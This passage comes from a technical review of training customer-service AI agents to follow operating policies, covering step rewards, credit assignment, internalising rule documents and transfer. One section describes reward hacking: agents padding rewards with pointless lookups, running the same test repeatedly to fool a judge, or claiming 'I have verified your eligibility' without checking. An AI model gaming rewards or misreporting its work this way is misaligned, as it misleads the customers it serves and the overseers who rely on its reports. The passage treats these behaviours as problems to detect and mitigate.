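The total weight is 14.5. If the agent cancels the ticket, then reads the reservation and pays the refund, it violates layers 3 and 4 and scores 1 − 7/14.5, or 0.52. If it does everything in order but refunds to a gift card, it violates only layer 6 and scores 0.93. The low weight suits arithmetic tasks, where one early mistake would otherwise spoil every later check. In the airline example, breaking the third rule would barely lower the score, so a company would have to set weights by how serious each violation is.

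### What AgentLTL's training taught

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 300 examples of three to eight tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_c", which multiplies a number by three and adds one. The prompt sets out a procedure, such as calling one tool on even results and another on odd ones. The tasks involve no customer. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from a correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to the reference sequence of calls.

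| Test | Tasks | Correct answers, before and after | Compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures, new numbers | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| Two held-out procedures | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Trained procedures, new tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Procedure and tools unlike any in training | 30 | 13.3% → 46.7% | 0.606 → 0.724 |

On the held-out procedures, accuracy rose by 38.5 points and compliance by 17.5. With new tool names such as "verify_checksum", accuracy rose by the same amount, but compliance rose by only 12.5 points. This is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of tool names. The held-out procedures are only partly new, because they involve a loop and a branch, which training included in other combinations. The last row is a stronger test of transfer, but it covers only one procedure.

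The results don't show that grading the procedure works better than grading the outcome, because they compare the trained model with the untrained one, not with a model trained on correct answers alone. In these tasks the agent normally needs to follow the procedure to get the right number, so rewarding the answer would also teach much of the procedure. In customer service, by contrast, an agent can cancel Ana's ticket correctly without checking anything.

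Training also made the model worse at one procedure, a small nested loop, where accuracy fell from six of seven tasks to one and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez say that the untrained model had passed almost vacuously because its very short sequences satisfied loose constraints, but that doesn't explain how it also got six answers right.

Vacuous passes would be a bigger problem with real operating policies. An agent that makes no calls satisfies the formula that requires reading before cancelling, as well as every outright prohibition. If the constraints contain only such rules, the agent scores a perfect 1, so the reward also needs to require the agent to do the work the customer is entitled to.

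### Whether to concentrate credit or spread it

The experiments so far mostly change what the reward measures. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test separately which turns should receive the reward. They collected one batch of conversations per trial on τ²-bench's retail tasks, then made a single training update to each of several copies of Qwen3-14B, using a different reward for each copy. The graded reward measures how much of the database the agent got right. The scores below measure partial success on held-out tasks.

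| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 52.2% |
| 1 or 0 for the outcome | 48.4% |
| Graded, spread over every turn | 56.3% |
| Graded, only on turns that improved the database | 51.0% |
| Graded, only on random turns | 51.3% |

A graded outcome reward helped, but concentrating its credit on the turns that made measurable progress worked no better than choosing turns at random. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the database check, which detects progress only when a call changes the database. In 98% of rollouts, all the detected progress came in one turn, usually the final write call. But success required five to eight calls, most of them lookups that change nothing, so rewarding the write call leaves those lookups without credit.

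They express this as a ratio, V_d = k/C, where C is the number of necessary steps and k is the number of those the check can detect. With one detectable step out of five to eight, the ratio is between 0.12 and 0.20. In a small artificial environment, concentrating credit worked better than spreading it only when the ratio exceeded about 0.8.

Temporal-logic rules could raise the ratio because they can check lookups as well as write calls. But when Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B extra information about credit from the answer key, concentrating credit still didn't beat spreading it evenly. The comparisons in the table also stop after one update, so they don't show how the methods compare over a full training run.

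A judge can assign credit correctly under some conditions. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who wants item A and will pay only by gift card. The agent selects item B, checks B's stock, and keeps using B after a tool result reveals the mistake. It then switches to A but charges a credit card.

The ECHO method splits the penalty for the wrong item between selecting B and ignoring the evidence. The judge assesses each turn using only what the agent had seen by then, so the stock check gets no extra penalty because the agent couldn't yet have known about the mistake. Switching back earns some credit, and the credit card error gets a separate penalty.

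An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40.56% on τ²-bench, 9.51 points higher than with the final reward alone and 2.77 points higher than a version that penalised only the first error. This is the clearest evidence here that grading individual turns can help in conversations with a customer. ECHO keeps the outcome reward on every turn and adds limited corrections to at most eight of them, which may be why it avoids the trouble that Tan and colleagues had. The choice of judge also affected the results, and the judge with the best tool-use score didn't produce the best agent.

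### Earning partial credit without doing the work

Partial credit gives an agent more ways to earn reward without helping the customer. If every lookup earns 0.3 points and the rewards are summed, an agent that opens ten irrelevant reservations earns 3 points, more than it would for one correct cancellation. An agent could also gain reward by making a mistake and then fixing it. ECHO limits this by capping the credit for a repair at a fraction of the penalty for the original error.

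*TRACE* (2026), a method for search agents, rewards each step by how much it improves an estimate of the agent's progress:

$$r_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

V(s_t) is the estimate before the step. A repeated search that adds nothing gets a reward of about zero, and the rewards for steps that lead away from the answer and back again cancel out. The estimate comes from the probability that a frozen model assigns to the known correct answer. A refund conversation has no single correct answer, so applying the idea there would require another measure of progress.

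Using a judge also creates new ways to game the reward. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), one criterion rewards repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The researchers added automatic checks for such habits. These checks can only subtract from the reward, so agents can't exploit them to earn points.

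In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored written answers against a list of criteria and sometimes gave credit to answers that merely claimed to meet them. At one stage of training, all eight answers got full marks for 41.2% of prompts, so GRPO could learn nothing from those scores. If the judge doesn't check the tool calls, a customer service agent could similarly learn to write "I have verified your eligibility" without opening the reservation.

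An agent can learn to raise the training judge's scores without giving better answers. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores don't, this is probably happening.

### When step rewards are worth using

Step rewards are most useful when a program can check whether the agent followed a rule but the outcome reward doesn't depend on it. In the earlier example, two of the four rollouts of Ana's task fail. The other two succeed and get the same advantage of +1, even though one of them skips the question.

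Subtracting 0.5 for the missing question lowers the advantage of the successful rollout that didn't ask to +0.30. Because this is still positive, training still makes cancelling without consent more likely. The advantage becomes negative only if the penalty exceeds two thirds. With a penalty of 1, it is −0.58, while the rollout that asked gets +1.73. The outcome reward still matters, because without it an agent could avoid the penalty by never cancelling anything.

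The comparison also needs at least one rollout in which the agent asks. If all four skip the question, they all lose the same amount, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A few SFT examples of asking could lead the agent to ask in some rollouts.

Step rewards are more likely to mislead when they measure activity, brevity or resemblance to one reference solution. An agent can then earn more reward by making pointless lookups, skipping a required confirmation or avoiding a sensible second check. It is still unclear whether better step rewards make customer service agents follow procedure more faithfully. The τ-bench and τ²-bench experiments above report task success or partial success, and none reports how many confirmations agents missed before and after training.

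## Can the rules be trained into the model so that the document is no longer needed?

Most of the training described so far leaves the operating policy in the agent's prompt. A model that had learned the rules thoroughly might not need the policy there, and removing it would save money because the model reprocesses it at every step of every conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, estimate that rule documents make up about 35% of the input tokens in τ-bench and can reach around 50,000 tokens in commercial products. They give no exact figures for the products because the prompts are proprietary.

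If an agent calls the model 20 times in a conversation and sends 50,000 tokens of rules each time, the rules add up to a million input tokens. With a 1,000-token document, the total is 20,000, so training the rules into the model saves much less. Software can also store and reuse its processing of a prompt that never changes, which saves part of the cost without any training.

### What internalisation means

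Internalisation is training a model to follow an operating policy whose text is no longer in its prompt. Liu and colleagues define the goal as making two outputs equivalent:

$$M_\theta(q, I, P) \sim M_\theta(q, I, \text{pid})$$

Here M_θ is the model with weights θ, q is the customer's request, I is a general instruction and P is the full rule document. On the right side, a short identifier, pid, replaces the document. With identifiers, one model can learn the rules in several documents or several versions of one document, but other software has to pick the right identifier for each request.

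Meeting this goal exactly would also preserve the model's mistakes. If the model skips Ana's confirmation when the rules are in its context, a model trained to match that behavior perfectly would skip it too. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training mainly on trajectories they know to be correct.

### Nested conditions are hard even with the document in the prompt

To find out which rules are hard to learn, Liu and colleagues built CC-Gen, a program that generates rule documents together with databases, tools, user requests and the correct actions. It controls four kinds of complexity:

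- Environmental complexity is the number of databases behind the tools.
- Task complexity is the number of task types and the number of values the agent has to work out for each.
- Workflow complexity is the depth of the nested if-else conditions that determine each value.
- Query complexity comes from special demands in the user's request.

The generated documents are abstract. In one, the agent must look up three linked records and finish "Task-Type-1" by passing five values to a tool, one of which is the average of two fixed numbers and a field from a record. The user states the whole request at the start and says nothing more. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can apply intricate rules, but it can't show whether the agent asks for consent or keeps to the rules when the user pushes back.

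The table gives success rates with the full document in the prompt. "5 tasks" means five task types with five values each, and depth is how deeply the conditions are nested.

| Model | 5 tasks, depth 1 | 5 tasks, depth 3 | 12 tasks, depth 1 | 12 tasks, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 53% | 71% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 6% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 33% | 44% | 7% |
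| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 3% | 11% | 0% |

These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably score higher, so the pattern is more useful than the exact scores. Deeper conditions lowered success for every model, most sharply when there were many values to compute. A task succeeds only if every value is right, so if errors were independent and nothing else went wrong, Qwen3-32B's fall from 71% to 11% would correspond to a fall in accuracy per value from about 97% to 83%. The number of databases hardly mattered in a separate test, where Qwen3-8B scored 91% with three databases and 88% with ten.

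### Teaching the document as well as the behaviour

The simplest way to train a document into the model is SFT on correct trajectories, with the identifier in place of the rules. Liu and colleagues tried this with 1,000 to 30,000 trajectories, each with written-out reasoning. Agents trained on 1,000 almost always failed. Even 30,000 weren't enough for deeply nested rules, probably because a random sample of conversations covers the branches unevenly. If a baggage rule has a special case for one customer in a thousand, 1,000 trajectories will contain about one example of it.

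Their alternative, Category-Aware Policy Continued Pretraining (CAP-CPT), adds a stage before SFT. The model that will learn the document sorts the document's statements into four categories, then generates different training data for each.

| Category | Example from the τ-bench airline | Main training data |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds take 5 to 7 business days | Paraphrases and questions |
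| Behavioural | List the details and get a "yes" before changing a booking | The same, plus about 1,000 demonstrations per rule |
| Simple conditional | Cancel only if no part of the trip has been flown | The same as factual, plus about 5,000 scenarios per rule |
| Complex conditional | Free bags depend on membership tier and cabin | The same as factual, plus about 5,000 scenarios per rule |

A scenario for the baggage rule contains a customer and a reservation from the database, a question about what the bags will cost, and a worked answer. Training then applies the SFT loss to every token, including the questions and the restated rules, as in ordinary pretraining. The model then goes through SFT as before. The next table shows success on documents with five tasks. Only the results in the first column were obtained with the rules in the prompt.

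| Model and depth of conditions | Untrained, rules in prompt | SFT, 1,000 | CAP-CPT and SFT, 1,000 | SFT, 30,000 | CAP-CPT and SFT, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 1 | 7% | 4% | 57% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, depth 3 | 1% | 0% | 36% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 1 | 82% | 3% | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, depth 3 | 53% | 1% | 16% | 36% | 47% |

The extra stage helped in every row of the table, and removing the document shortened the input by up to 97.3%. But even the gains with few trajectories came from training on a lot of data. For a document with five tasks of five values each, CAP-CPT can add as many as 125,000 synthetic scenarios.

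The paper describes its gains inconsistently. The abstract reports improvements of up to 41% and 22% for Qwen3-32B, which match percentage-point differences in the detailed results, such as the rise from 3% to 44% above. The introduction claims an improvement of over 10% in all scenarios, but the results don't support this, since one of the gains above is only two points. This section uses the figures from the detailed results.

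For Qwen3-32B, which could already use the document well, internalising the rules lowered the score on the deeply nested rules by six points. Liu and colleagues suspect that training on reasoning from another source overwrites some of what a strong model already does well. When they replaced the supplied reasoning with Qwen3-32B's own, the full method reached 58%, five points above the untrained model with the rules in its prompt. Every result is from a single training run, so that margin is uncertain.

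Two further comparisons, again with 30,000 trajectories and deeply nested rules, tested which parts of the method matter. The full method had a success rate of 47%. This fell to 42% when all the generated data was used for SFT, without a separate pretraining stage, and to 44% when the scenarios were left out. Liu and colleagues call the scenarios crucial, but three points is a small gain from by far the largest part of the data. The scenarios helped more with 1,000 trajectories, where removing them lowered success from 16% to 9%.

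### A small gain on τ-bench

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to τ-bench's retail tasks, after changing them so that the customer states everything at the start. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 31 of 115 tasks (26.96%) with the rules in its prompt, 27 (23.48%) after SFT without them, and 33 (28.70%) after the full method. The full method therefore succeeded on two more tasks than prompting, with an input that was 34.8% shorter.

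Retail is also a poor test of whether a model has internalised the rules, because GPT-4o lost only about four points there when Yao and colleagues deleted the document without any training. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with skill documents, the written instructions that agents fetch for particular kinds of work. They test a model without the document and count a high score as evidence that it has learned the document only if some other model does better with the document than without it. Nearly half of the high scores failed this check because they came from tasks on which no model benefited from the document.

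The sorting step is another weakness. On τ-bench's documents, the model found all the complex conditions but only 55% of the behavioural rules and 60% of the factual ones. A rule that it misses gets no training data of its own, and the agent can't look the rule up once the document is gone. Asking for confirmation is a behavioural rule, and the modified tasks couldn't show whether the agent had stopped following it, because they have no customer to answer.

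### Showing the rules only during training

Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise rules that examples cover poorly, but without the document the agent may never try the right action, which training could then reinforce. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with TriMPI, a training method for models that read images as well as text. Keeping the rules in the prompt during training and deleting them afterwards gave nearly random results, so TriMPI uses three stages.

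1. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of the rules, along with questions, reasoning and answers. The loss skips the images.
2. In SFT, the model learns to reason its way to the right answer without the rules in its prompt.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times without the rules and several times with them. The researchers call this step PolicyRollout.

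PolicyRollout puts both sets of answers into one GRPO group. Suppose all four answers without the rules are wrong, while two of the four with the rules are right. The first four alone would produce no update. In the combined group, the two right answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. The update then treats every answer o_i as if the model had written it without the rules. For a question x, it uses the ratio

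$$r_i(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)}$$

where π_old is the model before the update. The rules P appear in neither probability, even for answers that the model wrote with P in its prompt. Training therefore makes the right answers more likely in the situation the agent will face after deployment.

The researchers tested TriMPI on two kinds of rules. The first is a decision tree with six layers of questions about the shapes in a picture. One version of the tree is all text, and the other includes sample images. The second is a set of 24 rules about which version of a tool to call, depending, for example, on whether the user is a premium member. Training on the tool rules used only 451 examples. The table gives accuracy for the trees and, for the tool rules, the average of two scores, one for choosing the tool and one for filling in its arguments.

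| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text tree | Tree with images | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rules in prompt | 13.2% | 5.7% | 21.5% |
| SFT | 17.8% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 47.1% | 64.5% | 72.2% |
| Continued pretraining, SFT, then GRPO | 55.9% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| The same with PolicyRollout | 65.9% | 84.7% | 81.1% |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement on the trees. PolicyRollout adds ten points on the text tree but little on the tool rules. It also doubles the number of answers per question, which may explain part of its gain. Removing the rules shortened the prompt by up to 93.9% and cut the time to process it by up to 85.7%.

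The untrained model is a weak baseline because it could barely use the rules. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025, scored 90.1% on the text tree with the rules in its prompt, well above the trained model, but only 56.0% on the tool rules. As a side effect, training lowered the small model's accuracy at recognising harmful responses on a standard safety test from 87.2% to between 74.9% and 76.8%. With SFT followed by ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell as low as 47.7%.

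### Copying a model that still has the document

A later approach needs no answer key. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) let a student model write an answer without the prompt, then have a teacher model with the prompt assess each token of it. The loss for one answer is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} s_t(v)\,\log\frac{s_t(v)}{k_t(v)}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the student's answer, s_t(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v at position t without the prompt, and k_t(v) is the teacher's probability for the same token with the prompt. The inner sum, called a divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose that at the decisive point in Ben's conversation the student gives cancelling a probability of 80% and refusing 20%, while the teacher, which can read the rules,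 gives 10% and 90%. The divergence at that point is about 1.36, and it falls to zero as the student comes to agree. The student thus gets a correction at the exact place where it goes wrong.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.4% on medical questions without a system prompt written for them, 66.4% with the prompt, and 76.3% after this training with the prompt removed. The student beat a teacher of its own size, so some of the gain probably comes from practice on the training questions. Learning from its own answers also helped a student keep other skills. After training on a safety prompt, it scored about four points higher on medical questions than a student trained on the teacher's answers.

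Related methods train tool-using agents to work without written skills. *SKILL0* (2026) shows an agent the skill texts during reinforcement learning and removes them at run time, which keeps the context under 500 tokens per step. *SIRI* (2026) trains an agent on its skill-guided actions, but only from trajectories where the skill raised the task reward. That filter suits advice on how to win a game, but it could drop a rule about asking for confirmation, because asking rarely raises a reward based on the end state.

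None of these methods has been tested in a conversation with a customer who argues. CC-Gen and TriMPI's datasets are single-turn, and Ye and colleagues tested system prompts on individual questions. An agent might follow internalised rules well in a long conversation, since they can't get lost among earlier messages. But if Ben claims that the airline relaxed its cancellation rule last week, an agent without the document has nothing to check the claim against.

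### What happens when a rule changes

When the rules are in the prompt, a company can change one by editing a sentence. After internalisation, the quickest way to change a rule is to put the new one in the prompt, but the model may still follow the old one. Liu and colleagues tested this with two kinds of prompt. An override names the old document and states which parts have changed. A substitution provides a complete new document. The table shows Qwen3-32B's results with deeply nested rules, after training on 30,000 trajectories.

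| Test | Untrained, rules in prompt | SFT | CAP-CPT and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Override | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Substitution | 53% | 0% | 5% |
| Questions about the rules (score out of 100) | 76 | 0 | 13 |

The trained agents had largely lost the ability to follow a new document of the same type, even when given its full text. Their scores on a general test of instruction-following barely changed, so a company that ran only such a test would miss the loss. The agent also can't reliably explain its rules. Its score on questions about them fell from 59 when trained on 1,000 trajectories to 13 when trained on 30,000, while its task success rate rose from 16% to 47%.

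TriMPI's agents handled changed rules better than those of Liu and colleagues. The version trained with GRPO and PolicyRollout fell from 65.9% to 48.7% on the text tree, from 84.7% to 82.7% on the tree with images, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on the tool rules. Reinforcement learning may be the reason, but the two studies' models and tasks differ too much to tell.

Restoring the original document can also do harm. It lowered the same TriMPI agent's score on the text tree from 65.9% to 35.2%. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in 8 of 14 experiments that applied Ye and colleagues' method to medical and safety questions, puzzles and maths. In the worst case, a simple navigation game, restoring the text made the trained model lose 41.2% of the games it had won without it. The paper reduces the damage by adding a penalty whenever the model's output with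 the text differs from its output without it. In 12 of the 14 experiments, this lowered the share of correct answers that became wrong when the text was restored.

This remedy could cause problems for operating rules because it trains the model to behave the same whether or not the document is there, which is desirable only until the document changes. If the company later puts an amended version in the prompt, the model may have learned to ignore it. The experiments used the original text throughout, so they don't test this.

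The dependable option is to generate new data, retrain the model and repeat the tests each time a rule changes. Until that is finished, the agent applies the old rule. If the invented airline extended its cancellation window from 24 hours to 48, the agent would keep refusing cancellations from customers who had booked 30 hours earlier. Identifiers help a company keep versions apart, and Liu and colleagues trained one model on four documents at once with almost no loss. But each new version still needs its own training.

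Newer work tries to make that step almost instant. *Internalizer* (2026) uses a second network to convert a document of up to 4,096 tokens into a small set of add-on weights for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. With these weights and no document, the model predicted the next token of unseen documents correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without them. The method hasn't yet been tested on real tasks, so it's unclear whether the model would follow the rules it can recite. Storing separate weights for every document becomes impractical as documents accumulate, so *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine the weights. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) instead trains one artificial token to stand in for a whole prompt.

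Even if updates were instant, rules trained into the model would still be hard to audit. An auditor would have no text or code to read and could only infer a rule, such as a refund limit, by testing the agent on many cases.

A company can also shorten the prompt without giving up readable rules. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) turns a written procedure into a program that tracks the agent's progress and puts only the current step in the prompt. This helped two strong models but made weaker ones worse. Another option is to train a model to read rules at run time, as *BabelSafe* (2026) does with its safety classifier. After a second round of training with additional rules, the classifier scored equally well on the old and new rules.

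Internalisation therefore makes most sense for a long document that rarely changes and that an agent uses in very many conversations. Refund limits, fees and deadlines change more often and are easy to state exactly, so a company would do better to keep them in the prompt or in code. An agent could still internalise the surrounding procedure, such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it. The override results suggest that a trained agent may ignore the part that stays in the prompt, so a company should test this mixture before relying on it.

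## Does learned adherence carry over to new rules, tools and conditions?

Liu and colleagues found that agents that have internalised one version of a rule document cope badly with amendments to it. Agents can also face other kinds of change after training.

| What changes | Example for an agent trained in the invented airline |
|---|---|
| Tasks, under the same rules | A customer wants to cancel two tickets, only one of them insured |
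| Rules, in the same business | The cancellation window grows from 24 hours to 48 |
| The business | A hotel chain uses the agent, with its own rules and tools |
| Tool names | The cancellation tool gets a new name but works as before |
| Users | Customers are vaguer or more persistent than the simulated ones |
| Length | One conversation covers six requests |
| Checking | No program or person reviews what the agent did |

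A company that trains an agent for its own use mostly needs it to handle new tasks, real customers and long conversations. A vendor that sells one agent to many companies also needs it to follow documents and use tools it has never seen. Several things usually change at once in a new business, so a low score there doesn't show which change caused it. If only the tool names change, a drop in score can be attributed to the new names.

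### What the training studies held out

Researchers use "held out" for anything from a new customer at a shop the agent has seen before to a business it has never seen. The table shows what was new to the agent in each test and what it had seen before.

| Study | Held out | Not held out | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | Users' tasks; in further tests, the wording of the attacks or the whole office workspace | The attackers' goals, except in the workspace test; two of the workspace's tools; the checker's design | Violations: 37.2% → 10.3% (tasks), 37.7% → 11.0% (wording), 34.8% → 16.7% (workspace) |
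| Elkoussy and Perez | Two procedures; in another test, tool names | The loops and branches that make up the procedures; the arithmetic setting | Compliance: 0.628 → 0.803 (procedures), 0.647 → 0.772 (names) |
| Li and colleagues (ThinkingBox) | All 507 test tasks | The kinds of business, according to Microsoft's code repository | Success: 51.7% → 60.8% |
| Modecrua and colleagues | Revised airline tasks | The airline's rules and tools | Success: 58.0% → 69.5% |
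| Liu and colleagues (CC-Gen) | Amendments to a learned document | The rest of the document | Success: 53% with the rules in the prompt → 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues (MUA-RL) | The telecom business | The style of the benchmark's tasks | Success: 24.8% → 28.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues | The test's businesses, rules and tools | Practice with vague requests and forbidden actions | Retail success: 32.5% → 57.2% |

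Only Yu and Elkoussy and Perez measure adherence directly. The other scores are success rates.

The MUA-RL agent improved far more in retail and airline, where it had trained, than in telecom. Telecom is also harder in other ways, so the lack of training there may not explain the whole difference.

Modecrua and colleagues also tested an airline-trained agent in other businesses, where it scored 77.4% in retail and 32.0% in telecom. They call the retail result strong transfer, but they give no score for the untrained model in either business, so the effect of training there is unknown. They also describe retail as a trained domain in one place and an untrained domain in another. Training did improve the agent's airline score, even though DeepSeek-V3 played the customer in training and GPT-4.1 played the customer in the tests.

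Yu's workspace test is the most direct evidence that an agent can break fewer rules under a policy it hasn't trained on. However, the workspace policy was only partly new, because three of its four rules depend on whether the user had named the target or asked for the action, and the training rules used the same conditions. Yu also wrote the policy knowing which attacks the benchmark contained.

Training on 28 preference pairs lowered the agent's violations on new tasks from 29.5% to 17.3%, and the benefit levelled off somewhere between 56 and 113 pairs. A model that had to learn each rule separately would probably need more pairs, so these results also suggest that this agent learned one broad habit of acting only on what the user named.

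Elkoussy and Perez provide the best test of longer episodes. They trained an agent on short procedures, mostly of 3 to 7 tool calls, then tested it on a benchmark that requires between 2 and 50. Training raised correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2% and average compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. The untrained model made about 50 calls per task, often repeating itself, while the trained model made about nine. Neither model ever solved the procedure that combined nested loops with branching.

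In their results, compliance gains also shrank as the test procedures became less like the training examples. Compliance rose by 0.262 on procedures that had a simplified version in training, by 0.199 on those that recombined familiar parts, and by 0.118 on the one with no counterpart. Accuracy gains were less regular, at 43, 45 and 33 points respectively.

Because these episodes contain no conversation, they don't show whether an agent still asks for confirmation at the sixth request as reliably as at the first. The clearest evidence on transfer to different users is still the experiment by Phan and colleagues with unfamiliar simulators, which measured task performance rather than rule-following.

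### Can ordinary text replace practice in the test's own business?

If following an unfamiliar document is a general skill, an agent should learn it best from many different documents. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for that variety in web text. They found that roughly 14% of about 250,000 sampled passages described a multi-step procedure, such as how to claim reimbursement for a hospital bill.

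Their pipeline, GEM, turns these passages into training conversations:

1. A language model extracts the procedure and designs a tool for each step.
2. It writes a whole conversation in one pass, including the user's requests, the tools' replies and a system prompt with rules taken from the passage.
3. It rewrites the conversation with more tools, vaguer requests and longer chains of calls.
4. A program checks the format of every call, and a second model discards conversations in which the agent made up a value.

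For instance, a passage about photo editing produced a rule that font sizes must be between 8 and 96 points. In the resulting conversation, the agent refuses a size outside that range and suggests one inside it. The conversations average 46 turns and 16.3 tool calls, compared with 18.5 turns and 4.3 calls in APIGen-MT.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 10,000 GEM conversations. They compared the results with those from APIGen-MT and Simia, whose data comes from τ-bench's own retail and airline domains, and from Toucan, a general collection of tool-use data. The table gives average success on τ²-bench.

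| Training data | 8B, airline | 8B, retail | 32B, airline | 32B, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 38.2% | 21.0% | 43.2% |
| APIGen-MT | 23.5% | 42.5% | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Simia | 35.5% | 43.2% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| Toucan | 20.5% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 43.9% |
| GEM | 22.0% | 44.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% |

Training on web text helped the larger model about as much as training on the test's own businesses, with clearly better results in retail and slightly worse results in airline. The smaller model trained on web text did far worse than Simia in airline. A weaker model therefore still seems to benefit from practice with the actual rules, although the datasets also differ in size and in the models that wrote them.

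The retail result is weaker evidence of rule-following, because the text-trained agent gained most where success depends least on the rules. All the airline scores are also lower than an agent could get by never making a write call.

The claim that the training data is "strictly out-of-domain" has another problem. Some sample rules in the prompt that generates the conversations closely resemble the rules of τ-bench's shop. One lets an agent cancel an order only while it is pending, and another allows only one modification. If the generated conversations reuse these rules, some of the retail gain could come from training on rules similar to those in the test.

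Results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use in other simulated software, are better evidence of how broadly training carries over. GEM raised the larger model's multi-turn score from 28.4% to 44.9%, while APIGen-MT raised it only to 29.5%. Xu and colleagues left out Simia's scores because its data did so poorly, which they suspect is due to its narrow focus on τ-bench. Tool-use skill learned from text-derived practice therefore carries over well. Whether this practice also reduces rule violations is unknown, because none of these tests measures them.

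### Workflows that persist when the instructions change

Practice can also leave an agent with a fixed way of working that it keeps using after the instructions change. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CC-Gen, examined this in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 trajectories of programming agents. The agents fix reported software bugs and have no customer, but their prompt contains a plan with four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

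The researchers ran four models with this plan and with seven alternatives. These removed the plan or one of its phases, added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps. They scored each trajectory with

$$PC = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent performed. Order is the share of the plan's phases that the agent first reached in the prescribed sequence. Fidelity drops below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. The score is the geometric mean of the three, so an agent that finds the code, patches it and stops, performing two of four phases, scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

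Without a plan, each model followed its own routine. Devstral-small, a coding model, still went through most of the standard phases in order. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 usually went straight from finding the code to patching it. All four models fixed fewer bugs than with the plan.

The routines also persisted when the plan left out or moved a phase. After the researchers deleted the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept writing reproduction tests. When the plan put patching first, Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. An airline agent that routinely looks up, confirms and cancels bookings could similarly struggle if the company added an identity check at the start.

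Some of these departures were sensible. A plan for fixing bugs is advice, and a test that reproduces the bug is useful even if the plan doesn't mention it. In some cases the standard plan led an agent to write a faulty test and waste effort trying to pass it. After allowing for chance variation, each model fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. An operating policy leaves an agent less freedom, so a model may depart from binding rules less often than it departs from a bug-fixing plan.

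Elkoussy and Perez found a similar tendency in tasks with an explicit procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94.4% of the time but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, so strong models can evidently reach the right result without following the given procedure.

Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four programming models and helped DeepSeek-V3 keep to the plan. This supports the researchers' suspicion that a plan loses influence as the context fills up. It also suggests that repeating the relevant rule before the agent acts is an easy precaution in long conversations.

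They attribute the fixed routines to training and recommend fine-tuning models to follow whatever plan they are given, rather than one built-in plan. The inference about training is plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't retrain any. In customer service, the recommendation would mean varying the rules during training. If the cancellation window were 24 hours in some tasks and 48 in others, an agent would have to read the document to succeed reliably. Yu's workspace test comes closest to this, with two policies in training and a third in the test.

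### Habits that help in one test and hurt in another

Training can change how an agent conducts a conversation without teaching it anything about the rules. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik et al., 2026) compares two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained with GRPO on maths, structured output, office tool use and multiple-choice questions. One was also trained to follow instructions in Indian languages, with a reward for answering in the right script.

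The version with the extra language training scored 26.9 points higher on the telecom tasks and 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. These figures compare the two versions with each other, so they don't show whether either improved or declined from its starting point.

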